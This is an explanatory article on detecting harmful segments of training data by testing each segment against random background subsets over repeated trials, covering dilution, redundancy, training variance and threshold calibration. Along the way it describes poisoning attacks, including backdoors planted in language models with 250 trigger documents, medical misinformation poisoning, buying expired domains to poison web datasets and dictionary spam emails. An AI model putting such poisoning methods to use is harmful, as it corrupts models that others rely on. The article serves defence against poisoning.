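# Estimating whether one segment of a large training set is harmful, using random background subsets and repeated trials

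## What is a training segment, and when is it harmful?

A machine learning model takes its behaviour from its training data. For most large models those data come from many sources that the developer does not control, such as websites, user accounts, sensors or hospitals, and one bad source can make the finished model worse. A developer who suspects a particular source can train two models, one with that source's data and one without, and compare how well they perform. With thousands of sources, though, the difference may be too small to measure. In 2018 the IBM researchers Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, proposed a way round this: add the suspect data to a small random selection of the other data, train with and without them, and average the difference over several repetitions. (IoT, the "Internet of Things", means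 networks of connected sensors and devices.)

### Poisoning, and a factory that misleads its sensor

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to damage or steer the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts these attacks by their result. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on nearly everything. Targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Only a few cases have been documented. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be offensive in less than a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would get through.

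Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of an environmental regulator that installs sensors around each factory to measure the chemical make-up of its emissions. The regulator combines these readings with data on overall air quality, trains a model to learn which chemicals make the air worse, and uses the model to regulate what factories may emit. The managers of a factory that emits a lot of one harmful chemical want the model to miss the connection, so they release the chemical right beside the sensor when they expect the air to be very good. The readings are accurate and nobody has broken into the sensor, but the training data now contain many cases where the chemical level is high and the air is clean, so the model learns that the chemical does no harm at this location.

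The scenario is invented, but people do tamper with sensors in roughly this way. According to TRT World's *China punishes officials for tampering with air quality readings*, officials in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang sprayed water on air-quality sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed sensors with cotton. The problem persists, and Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) describes a new environmental code, in force since August 2026, that bans interfering with sampling and altering monitoring conditions. These officials weren't trying to affect a model, but the same tampering would poison a model trained on the readings.

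### Provenance and segments

Provenance is the record of where a data point came from and how it was processed. For a sensor reading, it might include the device, its firmware version, the location and the time. A segment is all the training data that share one origin, such as one sensor, one account or one website.

The developer decides which part of the provenance defines the segments, and should base this choice on what an attacker could control. A factory manager, for example, can reach only the sensors at one factory. Segmenting by sensor or by factory would therefore concentrate the poisoned data, while segmenting by hour of the day would spread it across all the segments. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 forerunner by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of credit-card fraud. A fraudster who wants to corrupt a fraud detector can misreport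 many details of a transaction, but not the account to which the card company posts it, so the account is a good basis for segments.

Although the poison consists of individual data points, it makes sense to judge a whole segment because a single point usually changes a model very little, and the number of models to train grows with the number of points tested. An older defence, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), does test points individually. It trains a classifier on a base set, adds one candidate point, trains again, and rejects the point if the second classifier makes substantially more errors on examples with known labels.

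Baracaldo and colleagues observe that attackers can typically compromise some data sources but not all of them, so if one reading from a sensor is poisoned, the others from that sensor probably are too. Judging those readings together makes their effect larger and easier to detect. It also cuts the number of retrainings by a factor of roughly *m*, the average number of points per segment. In one of the 2018 experiments, twelve simulated devices supplied 100 training points each, so a segment test needs about twelve retrainings instead of the 1,200 or more that a point-by-point test would need.

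A segment can contain both good and harmful data, a problem that is less visible in the experiments. In the 2017 simulations, compromised devices sent only poison and honest devices sent none. But a real hacked account may hold years of ordinary posts from before the hack, and a factory manager may cheat only on some days. The good data offset part of the damage, and a developer who rejects the segment loses them too. Narrower segments, such as one account in one month, reduce this problem, but each has a smaller effect and there are more of them to test.

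### The assumption that nobody can forge provenance

The method depends on the assumption that attackers can change the readings and labels but not the record of where the data came from. If they could change that record, a polluter could attribute its readings to a hundred other factories, spreading the poisoned data thinly over a hundred segments. It could also attribute them all to a competitor, and the regulator would throw out the wrong factory's data.

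The assumption is reasonable for sensors. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest equipping each sensor with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose manufacturing irregularities serve as a fingerprint, so that it can sign its readings in a way no other sensor can imitate. A blockchain or similar store then keeps anyone from rewriting the records. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US and allied agencies, similarly recommends a cryptographically signed provenance database that lets users add entries but never change them.

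Even a perfect record of where a data point came from doesn't show who controlled that source. This matters little for a hacked Twitter account, since the hacker's tweets still land in that account's segment, but it matters more for websites. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. The recorded address stays correct when the owner changes, and someone who buys twenty expired domains appears in the data as twenty unrelated segments, each with a fraction of the total effect. Treating each website as one segment is therefore much less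 reliable than treating each sensor as one.

### The trusted set

To compare the performance of two models, the developer needs a trusted set, meaning data known to be legitimate and untouched by the attacker. The regulator could get one by having its own staff watch over certain sensors or by checking a sample of readings by hand.

A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows what happens otherwise. Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 legitimate points for a simple classifier whose correct dividing line lay at 0, then added 30 poisoned points, which pushed the line to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training data brought the line back to −0.20, close to its correct position. But on evaluation data that still contained poison from the same source, the repaired model scored 78% and the poisoned one 82%, so the test would have wrongly judged the poisoned source harmless. When they also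 removed that source's points from the evaluation data, removing the poison from the training set raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. Their fallback for developers with no trusted set uses this same step, excluding each segment from the data used to evaluate it.

The trusted set also has to be big enough. In one of the 2018 experiments, the defence needed about 100 trusted points to do better than no defence, and about 380 to come close to perfect detection. The data were synthetic and easy, with only two features, so these figures are not a guide for anything larger.

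### Harm as a difference between two models

Harm, in this setting, is a counterfactual: how much better would the model have been without the segment? Let *S* be the suspect segment and *B*ₜ the other training data in trial *t*. Let *P*(*D*) be the performance, on the trusted set, of a model trained on data *D*, measured so that higher is better. With *T* trials, the harm score is

$$H(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P(B_t) - P(B_t \cup S)\Big]$$

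A positive score means the models did better without the segment, so the segment is harmful, while a negative score means it helped. If accuracy averages 91% without the segment and 88% with it, the harm score is +3 percentage points. For a measure where lower is better, such as an error rate or the share of toxic replies, the harm score uses the negative of the measure.

The 2017 version of the method rejected a segment on any positive difference. This is too strict, because two trainings on the same data rarely give identical models, so a harmless segment will sometimes show a small positive difference by chance. The 2018 version rejects a segment only when its score exceeds a threshold.

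By the formula, whether a segment is harmful depends on *B*ₜ, the training method and *P*, as well as on the segment itself. For example, readings from a mediocre sensor may improve a model that has no other data from that district and worsen one that has plenty.

### The verdict depends on the measure

Baracaldo and colleagues used classification accuracy in their 2017 experiments but say that any performance metric would work in principle. They are right, so the developer has to choose the metric, which is the hardest choice in the procedure.

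A spam filter can fail by letting spam through or by blocking legitimate mail, and an attacker may want only one of these. Barreno and colleagues therefore had RONI track correct answers on spam and on legitimate mail separately, and reject a point if either fell significantly. In the factory example, a model that has missed one chemical may still predict air quality well on most days, so the regulator would do better to score the models on the days when that chemical was high.

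Hospital data give a clear example of how an average can hide poor accuracy on one group. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find diseases in chest X-rays, first on one hospital's images and then on two hospitals' images together, and tested them on patients from both. They split the test patients into four groups (with and without the disease, at each hospital) and recorded accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 43% of the 108 combinations they tried, even though the added images came from a hospital in the test. The likely reason is that the models learned a shortcut. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model can recognise the hospital from artefacts in the image and guess accordingly, which works for sick patients at A and healthy patients at B but fails for everyone else. Accuracy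 on the groups shifted in this pattern in 37 of the 47 combinations where worst-group accuracy fell. Earlier work by Zech and others, cited in *When More is Less*, had found that training on two sources raised *average* accuracy. A second hospital can therefore have a negative harm score on one measure and a positive score on the other.

The same segment can be harmful or helpful within a single experiment, depending on what the developer does after training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose as an almost purely toxic source. The share of 4chan data ranged from 0 to 25%. Models trained on more of it wrote more toxic text but were also better at recognising toxicity, and a moderate amount improved their general knowledge.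 When the researchers then steered the models away from toxic output by adjusting their internal activations, models trained with some 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained without any. The 4chan segment is therefore harmful for a developer who releases the raw model but apparently not for one who steers it afterwards, though the study trained only two models per mixture and all of them were small.

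Backdoors are the extreme case, because their harm shows only on a measure that the defender may be unable to construct. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) inserted 250 poisoned documents into the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. On ordinary prompts, such a segment would have a harm score of about zero. On prompts with the trigger, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visible damage.

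Training data can cause harm that the usual tests miss, even without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. This is consistent with NIST's judgement that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

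### Malicious data and data that are merely bad

The harm score does not take intent into account. If a sensor that a manager has doused with water and a sensor with a leaking case send the same readings, they get the same score. The NSA guidance treats poisoning separately from honest errors, duplicates, statistical bias and drift (gradual change in the data a system receives), and notes that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by malice. The test cannot separate poisoning from these other problems. The hospitals in the X-ray study were honest, and their data still did damage. Malicious data can also be harmless. When Souly and colleagues used 100 poisoned documents instead of 250, the backdoor failed, and a correct test would not flag those documents as harmful.

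The size of the effect is at most a hint about whether the harm is deliberate. Carlini and colleagues observe that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their labels, but that a tiny amount of deliberately designed error is enough to cause chosen mistakes. A small segment with a large harm score is therefore more suspicious than a large segment with the same score, though this is not proof. Closer inspection may not settle the question either. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack.

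The intent behind a segment doesn't affect whether to train on it as it stands, but it does affect what to do next. Honest data can often be repaired. When Compton and colleagues evened out the disease rates between the two hospitals, results improved in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, and in 33 of those, training on both hospitals then gave better results than training on one. A source that is cheating will presumably adapt to any repair. To punish it, a regulator needs evidence of the act itself. China's environment ministry focused on the act when it objected to the spraying of sensors "whether or not it has an obvious impact on emissions data".

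## Why can the effect of one segment vanish in a large training set?

Suppose the regulator collects readings from 1,000 factories instead of ten, and one factory is cheating. The leave-one-out effect is the difference in performance on the trusted set between a model trained on all the data and one trained without that factory's sensor. In a large dataset, the measured effect is often zero, or a small number with a random sign, even when the cheating is severe. The effect itself shrinks because the cheater supplies only a small share of the data and other sensors may carry the same information. What remains can be hidden by random variation between training runs, or by a trusted set too coarse to register the change.

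### Dilution

Take the simplest possible model, a single number: the average of all past readings, which the regulator uses to predict future ones. There are *K* sensors with equally many readings. The honest sensors average μ and the doctored one averages μ + δ, so the overall average is

$$\frac{(K-1)\mu + (\mu+\delta)}{K} = \mu + \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Without the doctored sensor the average is μ, so this sensor moves the model by δ/*K*. If the true level is 50 and the doctored sensor reads 60, the average is 51 with ten sensors and 50.01 with a thousand. Roughly the same holds for bigger models, because developers usually fit them by minimising the average loss (a measure of error) over the training data, where each of *K* equal segments has weight 1/*K*.

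The damage to performance can shrink even faster. If the trusted readings scatter around μ with variance *s*², a prediction θ has a mean squared error of *s*² + (θ − μ)². The doctored sensor therefore increases the error by δ²/*K*², an increase of 1 with ten sensors and 0.0001 with a thousand. The loss is flat near its minimum, so a small shift in the prediction barely raises it.

Real models don't sit exactly at the lowest point. Suppose the other sensors average μ + *e* instead of μ. Adding the doctored sensor then changes the squared error by

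$$\frac{2e(\delta-e)}{K} + \frac{(\delta-e)^2}{K^2}$$

If *e* does not depend on the number of sensors, the first term dominates and the effect falls as 1/*K*. A finite trusted set is enough to cause this, since its average is never exactly μ. If *e* is only the sampling error of the other sensors, it shrinks as 1/√*K* and the first term as 1/*K*^1.5. Sampling errors are as often positive as negative, so most of that term cancels when averaged over many samples, and the average effect falls as 1/*K*². When *e* and δ have opposite signs, the false readings offset an error the model already had, so the harm score can be negative and a doctored sensor can look useful.

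*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rates for the effect of adding one point to *k* others. The effect shrinks as 1/*k* or 1/*k*^1.5 for a broad family of models with smooth, convex losses, and the expected effect shrinks as 1/*k*² in linear regression. In linear regression, an added point lowers the model's error on average unless the point's own squared error is more than twice the noise variance, so a single point must be quite bad to do harm. Readings from a sensor with a constant offset become harmful at smaller errors, because the offset doesn't average out across them.

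Some poisons still have an effect in a large training set. For example, Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor with 250 documents in both small and large training sets.

### How fast the effect decays in practice

Covert and colleagues also measured the decay. They define a point's contribution as the loss of a model trained without it minus the loss of a model trained with it, which is the harm score with the sign reversed. Their law concerns the expected contribution of a point *z* to a random training set of size *k*:

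$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}}$$

*c* sets the size and sign of the contribution, and α sets how fast it fades. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −α.

To test it, they chose ten sizes between 100 and 1,000, drew random training sets of each size, trained with and without the point each time, and averaged the differences. For logistic regression they did this for 1,000 points, with 1,000 draws per size. Support vector machines (another kind of classifier) and small neural networks gave noisier results, so for those they used 5,000 draws per size and only 200 points. The data were particle-physics measurements, small photographs and film reviews. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the straight lines accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in expected contributions (measured by R²). Most of the exponents lay between 1 and 1.5. Ten times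 as much data cuts a point's effect to a tenth if the exponent is 1, and to about a thirtieth if it is 1.5.

One would expect exponents in this range from ordinary scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as the training set grows. A common form for the loss with *k* training points is ε + *b*/*k*^λ, where ε is the error that no amount of data removes. Adding one point lowers the loss by roughly the slope of this curve, *b*λ/*k*^(λ+1), so the average point should have an exponent of 1 + λ. But individual points have different exponents, so their ranking can change with the size of the dataset.

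The evidence for the law is limited. The sizes span only a factor of ten, the models are simple, and the predictions became less accurate when Covert and colleagues extended the lines beyond about 2,500 points. They studied single points and suggest that the same approach would work for a fixed subset of the data, such as a segment, but they didn't test this. The simple average gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from segments, though I would not rely on the exact exponent.

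A smaller experiment shows the decay with data that are actually bad. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2022) took sets of 200 labelled points and gave a random 10% the wrong label. They then computed how much mislabelled and correctly labelled points contributed to accuracy in subsets of every size. The two groups' contributions differed clearly in small subsets. In subsets of more than 150 points, the 95% confidence bands overlapped on every dataset they plotted, and near the full 200 the difference was about zero. The leave-one-out effect of a bad point can therefore disappear even in a training set that is small by modern standards.

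### Redundancy

A segment can also have no leave-one-out effect because the remaining data provide the same information. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) train a small neural network on eight points in four separate clusters, of three, two, two and one points, and test it on items from each cluster. The network gets a cluster's test items right if at least one of that cluster's points is left in the training set, and gets them all wrong if none is.

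If we remove one point from the cluster of three, the two that remain support the same answers, so the model's answers don't change. The same is true of the clusters of two. The leave-one-out effect is therefore zero for all seven clustered points and nonzero only for the isolated one, although removing any whole cluster would ruin the model's performance on the answers that cluster supports.

This is different from dilution, because each cluster of two makes up a quarter of the training data and its points still score zero. More repetitions don't help, since each one gives zero. A point from the cluster of three matters only when the training set contains neither of the other two points in that cluster.

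Harmful data can be redundant in the same way. If a factory's managers doctor the data from two sensors, removing one sensor's data leaves the other's to support the same false conclusion, so each sensor looks harmless on its own. The developer has to remove both sensors' data to see the damage. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report that the influence of a group of related training examples is often larger than the sum of their individual influences. In the cluster of three, the individual effects add up to zero while the group effect is large. This is another reason to judge all the data from one origin together, and a reason to worry about an attacker who controls several origins.

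Something similar to the artificial eight-point example happens with photographs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for training images that had a large effect on the model's answer to a particular test image. They found 1,462 test images with at least one such training image, and 1,298 of these had exactly one. A training image that makes a visible difference is usually the only one of its kind. But they searched only among unusual training images whose labels the model had memorised, so the count doesn't show how common redundancy is in the rest of the dataset.

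### Training variance

Training a neural network twice on identical data gives two different models with different scores, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. The hardware may also add small differences.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Picard on 50 runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 0.5 points. Suppose a bad segment lowers this model's accuracy by 0.05 points, and a developer compares one run trained with the segment to one trained without it. The difference in accuracy between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so if the noise follows a normal distribution,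 the bad segment will look helpful in about 36% of such comparisons.

Other measures can be far noisier than accuracy. The same paper measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which the model's answer provably stays the same under any small change to the input. Over only ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8 points, and the best and worst models differed by 83 points. A developer who used it to measure harm would learn almost nothing from comparing a single pair of models.

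Researchers often overlook this variance because the usual error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project on fine-tuning language models in which researchers compared many training recipes before checking how much the results of one recipe varied. When they retrained that recipe, changing only the seed, the training variance was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their benchmark to resolve.

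Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared training variance with leave-one-out effects. They used very small training sets of 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs, and measured how leaving out each training image changed the loss on each test image. For both the full and the reduced data, they collected 50 versions of the model by saving five stages from each of ten runs. They computed a p-value for each pair of training and test images. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that an effect stands out from the noise. With random initial values, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs.

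When every run started from the same initial values and only the data order varied, the average p-values fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. More complex models were noisier. On the digits, with only the data order varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer one and 0.79 for a vision transformer, a more complex image model. The true p-values are probably higher, because Nguyen and colleagues compared each of the 50 models with each of the 50 others and treated the 2,500 differences as separate observations, which makes p-values too small. They still found some pairs with a clear and consistent effect in nearly every experiment.

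Fixing the seed, as *MAGIC* (2025) does, gives both models the same initial values and data order, so any difference between them comes from the data. But the result applies only to that run. A developer deciding whether to keep a source in future trainings needs the average effect over runs, and the effect under one seed may be far from it. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, matched the initial values and data order within each comparison and still averaged over 50 seeds.

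### The resolution of the trusted set

Accuracy on a trusted set of 1,000 items changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, because each item is 0.1% of the set. If removing a segment raises the true accuracy by 0.03 points, a single comparison will show either no change or a change of at least 0.1 points. With 100 trusted items, the steps are a full percentage point.

Averaging accuracy over many training runs gives finer values, because different borderline items flip between right and wrong each time, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of test items. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) separates the variation between seeds from the variation due to the test items. For a model with accuracy *p* on *m* items, the items contribute a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. At 90% accuracy and 1,000 items, this is a standard deviation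 of about 0.95 percentage points, which retraining doesn't change because the items stay the same.

Much of this error cancels when the developer tests both models on the same items, because an item that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference. The remaining error depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 1,000 items and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, the difference has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 items. This is 0.45 points, fifteen times the effect of 0.03 points. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.03 points at the same rate of disagreement would take more than 200,000 trusted items, which few developers have.

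The loss is a finer measure than accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 71% instead of 70%, its loss falls while its accuracy stays the same. Covert and colleagues used the loss on 1,000 test items, and such small contributions would have been much harder to track using accuracy. The loss is still affected by training variance and by an unrepresentative trusted set, and it may not be what the developer cares about.

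### A real effect under the noise

A segment may have no effect at all if single comparisons give random-looking results. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, tested this for single training examples. They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it with one example removed at a time. They also predicted the effect of each removal with a method that traces how giving an example less weight would change every step of training. For single runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was about zero.

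When outputs were averaged over hundreds of seeds, however, the correlation between the predicted and actual averages approached 90%. If removing an example had no effect, using more seeds would not have improved the predictions. The seeds for the full and reduced datasets were also chosen independently, so shared randomness can't explain the agreement. The shifts were therefore real, though tiny compared with the spread between runs. The experiment used one small network on one easy task, so it shows that leave-one-out effects can exist under heavy noise, but not how often they do.

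The harm score compares averages, so it would also mostly miss a segment whose main effect is on how much predictions vary from run to run. In a simpler task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Careful pairing can detect an effect smaller than the variation between training runs without requiring hundreds of runs. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compares training recipes for small models, using three seeds on each of ten splits of the data. One difference was 0.445 percentage points, only a third of the standard deviation between runs. Its confidence interval still excluded zero because the researchers compared matched results within each split. Another difference, of 0.312 points, had an interval that included zero.

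An effect can exist even when a search fails to find it. An earlier team reported that it had tried and failed to find individual training digits in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, that influenced the answer to individual test digits. Feldman and Zhang found such pairs in the same dataset with a more efficient method. They took the earlier failure as evidence that direct leave-one-out testing takes too much computation even on MNIST, one of the smallest and easiest commonly used datasets.

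### The cost of brute force

In principle, a developer can overcome training variance by running enough trainings. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Feldman and Zhang calculate how many runs it would take to measure how each training point affects the chance of a correct answer on a test item. One run gives only a right or wrong answer, so estimating this chance with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² runs. For *n* training points, the total is about *n*/σ². With 50,000 points and σ = 0.1, that is five million trainings. An uncertainty of ten percentage points is still coarse, and reducing it to one point (σ = 0.01) would take 500 million trainings.

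Recent work still needs many training runs, even on a small scale. *LoRIF* measured the effects of just 50 text passages out of 1,024 on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one full model and 50 reduced ones, a total of 2,550 trainings.

Measuring segments instead of individual points takes fewer trainings, because there are fewer segments. If the 50,000 points come from 500 accounts, the same formula gives 50,000 trainings instead of five million, and a developer who suspects only one account needs a few hundred. But these figures assume a fixed σ, and the σ that the developer needs falls as dilution shrinks the effect. Suppose the effect falls as 1/*K* while the training variance stays the same. With ten times as many segments, the effect is a tenth as large, so detecting it takes a hundred times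 as many runs. Each run also processes ten times as much data, so the total compute rises about a thousandfold. If the effect falls as 1/*K*^1.5, the compute rises about ten thousandfold. Under the same assumptions, training on a tenth of the segments reduces the compute by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand.

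## How does the test with random background segments work?

Training on a small part of the data increases the effect of one segment and reduces the compute each run needs. Spam researchers used this approach in 2008 to test whether single emails were harmful, and Baracaldo and colleagues applied it to segments in 2018.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed RONI in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. They were worried about emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the filter trains on such an email as spam, it begins to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. About 100 of these emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless.

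To judge a suspect email, the test draws 20 emails at random from the mail available for training and another 50 for validation. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and a second on the same 20 plus the suspect, then counts how many more of the 50 validation emails the second filter gets wrong. It does this five times with fresh draws, averages the changes, and discards the suspect if adding it makes the filter significantly worse.

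The formula in SpamBayes shows how much a small training set magnifies the suspect's effect. Leaving out a smoothing step, the spam score of a word is

$$\frac{u}{u+v}$$

where *u* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *v* is the share of legitimate emails that do. Take a word that occurs in 10% of both, so that its score is 0.5. In a training set of ten spam and ten legitimate emails, one dictionary email raises *u* from 1/10 to 2/11, and the score jumps to 0.645. With 5,000 emails of each kind, *u* goes from 500/5,000 to 501/5,001 and the score only reaches 0.50045. The shift is more than 300 times smaller.

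Harmless emails also have larger effects in a small training set. Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary emails. On average over the five draws, each dictionary email made the filter stop recognising at least 6.8 legitimate emails, while an ordinary spam email had this effect on at most 4.4. Rejecting every email with a negative impact would therefore have removed some harmless ones, so the cut-off had to lie between 4.4 and 6.8. The gap was this wide partly because the attack was crude. By the paper's word counts, one dictionary email contains about as many words as 340 ordinary emails.

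In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) added a rule for setting the cut-off. He sets aside some of the training emails (25 legitimate and 25 spam in his experiment) and measures each one's impact the same way as a suspect's. A suspect fails if its impact is more than three standard deviations below the median impact of these calibration emails. His experiment used fewer and larger samples than the 2008 version, with three sets of 100 training emails, each paired with 100 emails for measuring accuracy.

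### Removing one segment from the full dataset

The 2017 method of Baracaldo and colleagues tested segments instead of single emails, but it no longer used a small random training set. The algorithm trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the segment in question, then compares them on the trusted set. If the second model does better by any margin, the algorithm immediately deletes the segment and continues to the next one with the remaining data. With one comparison per segment, *K* segments require about *K* trainings on nearly the full dataset.

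Because deletion is immediate, the order of the segments matters. A segment tested late may be compared against a cleaner dataset than one tested early, and a wrong deletion changes the data for every later comparison. The developer also has to wait for each result before starting on the next segment, since the result determines what to train on.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated ten or twelve devices, each supplying about a tenth of the data. In 2018 they noted that with many segments the effect of a single one "may be negligible", and proposed training on small random backgrounds in such cases. IBM's description of the project, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the name "provenance-based RONI", which fits this version better than the first because it restores the random sampling of the original RONI.

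In 2017, they had suggested using part of the trusted set as the background instead. The developer would train one model on trusted data alone and another on trusted data plus the suspect segment. This background contains no poison, and they expected it to work better when much of the untrusted data is bad. However, the trusted set would have to be big enough to train a model and still leave plenty of data for evaluation.

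### The 2018 procedure

To test a segment *S* in a dataset of *K* segments, the developer first chooses the background size *b*, the number of trials *T* and a threshold. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 segments and "several" trials. The test then goes as follows:

1. Draw *b* segments at random from the other *K* − 1. These are the background *B*₁.
2. Train one model on *B*₁ and another on *B*₁ plus *S*, using the same training method.
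3. Measure the performance of both models on the trusted set, and subtract the performance with *S* from the performance without it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new random backgrounds *B*₂ to *B*ₜ, where *t* = *T*.
5. Average the *T* differences. This average is the harm score *H*(*S*).
6. Reject *S* if *H*(*S*) is above the threshold.

The two models in a trial share the same background segments, so if those segments contain poor data, both perform worse and much of the drop in performance cancels in the difference between their results.

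The developer can draw all the backgrounds before training anything, so no training run depends on the result of another, and all 2*T* models can train at the same time on separate machines. With enough machines, the whole test takes about as long as training one small model, even when the developer tests many segments at once. The 2017 algorithm has to run its comparisons in order, because each deletion changes the data for the next comparison.

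The runs also take little compute. Suppose there are 1,000 segments of equal size, and the developer uses 15 background segments and five trials. The ten models then train on 5 × (15 + 16) = 155 segments' worth of data. If compute is proportional to the amount of data, this is about 16% of the compute needed to train once on the full dataset. Testing all 1,000 segments this way takes as much compute as 155 training runs on the full dataset, compared with about 1,000 for the 2017 algorithm.

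Small backgrounds also reduce redundancy, an advantage that Baracaldo and colleagues don't mention. If a factory's managers have doctored two sensors out of 1,000 and the developer tests the first, a random background of 15 includes the second in only 1.5% of trials. The other trials measure the damage from the first sensor alone.

### Calibrating the threshold

Most harmless segments improve the model a little, and noise can raise or lower their scores. Calibration measures how much performance changes when the added data are legitimate. In each calibration trial, Baracaldo and colleagues remove one random segment from the untrusted data and randomly select the same amount of data from the trusted set. They train one model with these legitimate data and one without, then record the difference in performance on the rest of the trusted set. Their experiments used 20 calibration trials and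 set the threshold at the mean of the 20 differences plus one standard deviation.

This threshold is fairly low. If the differences are normally distributed, about 16% of harmless segments exceed it. Baracaldo and colleagues say users can adjust it depending on whether they would rather lose good data or keep poisoned data. They also suggest tuning it on separate data, or modelling the distribution of the differences and choosing a p-value. Nelson's cut-off of three standard deviations is much higher, and only about 0.1% of harmless emails would fall beyond it under a normal distribution. In his experiment, however, about 3% of ordinary emails failed the test, so using the actual spread of the calibration scores is safer than assuming a normal distribution.

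Calibration has to use the same background size as the test, because the harm scores of harmless segments depend on how much other data there is. A harmless segment improves the model more when added to 15 others than to 999, so its average score is further below zero with the smaller background. Its scores also vary more, because a model trained on little data is more sensitive to which data it gets. Baracaldo and colleagues describe calibration only for the full untrusted dataset and don't explain how to adapt it to random backgrounds.

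Suppose, with invented figures, that harmless segments have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points in the full dataset. On backgrounds of 15 segments, the average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 1.0. Calibrating on the full dataset gives a threshold of 0.1, which about 34% of harmless segments would exceed when tested on small backgrounds. Calibrating on small backgrounds gives a threshold of 0.7, which the intended 16% would exceed. But 0.7 is seven times too high for a test on the full dataset, where even a badly poisoned segment may score below it. Nelson avoided this problem by testing his calibration emails with the same procedure as the suspect emails.

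The number of trials should match too. The average of five differences varies less than a single difference, by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. If the developer calibrates the threshold on single differences but tests with a five-trial average, the threshold is too high and the test misses more bad segments. The simplest solution is to run the complete test on each legitimate segment, with the same *b* and *T*. For 20 legitimate segments and the sizes above, this takes about as much compute as three full trainings, and the developer has to do it only once.

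The choice of legitimate data also affects the calibration. A real segment comes from one place and reflects that place's peculiarities, whereas a random selection of trusted points may mix many places. Segments assembled from random points resemble one another more than real ones do, so the calibration underestimates how much legitimate segments differ, and the test becomes more likely to reject a legitimate but unusual sensor. If the trusted set has provenance records, the developer can avoid this by drawing whole trusted segments.

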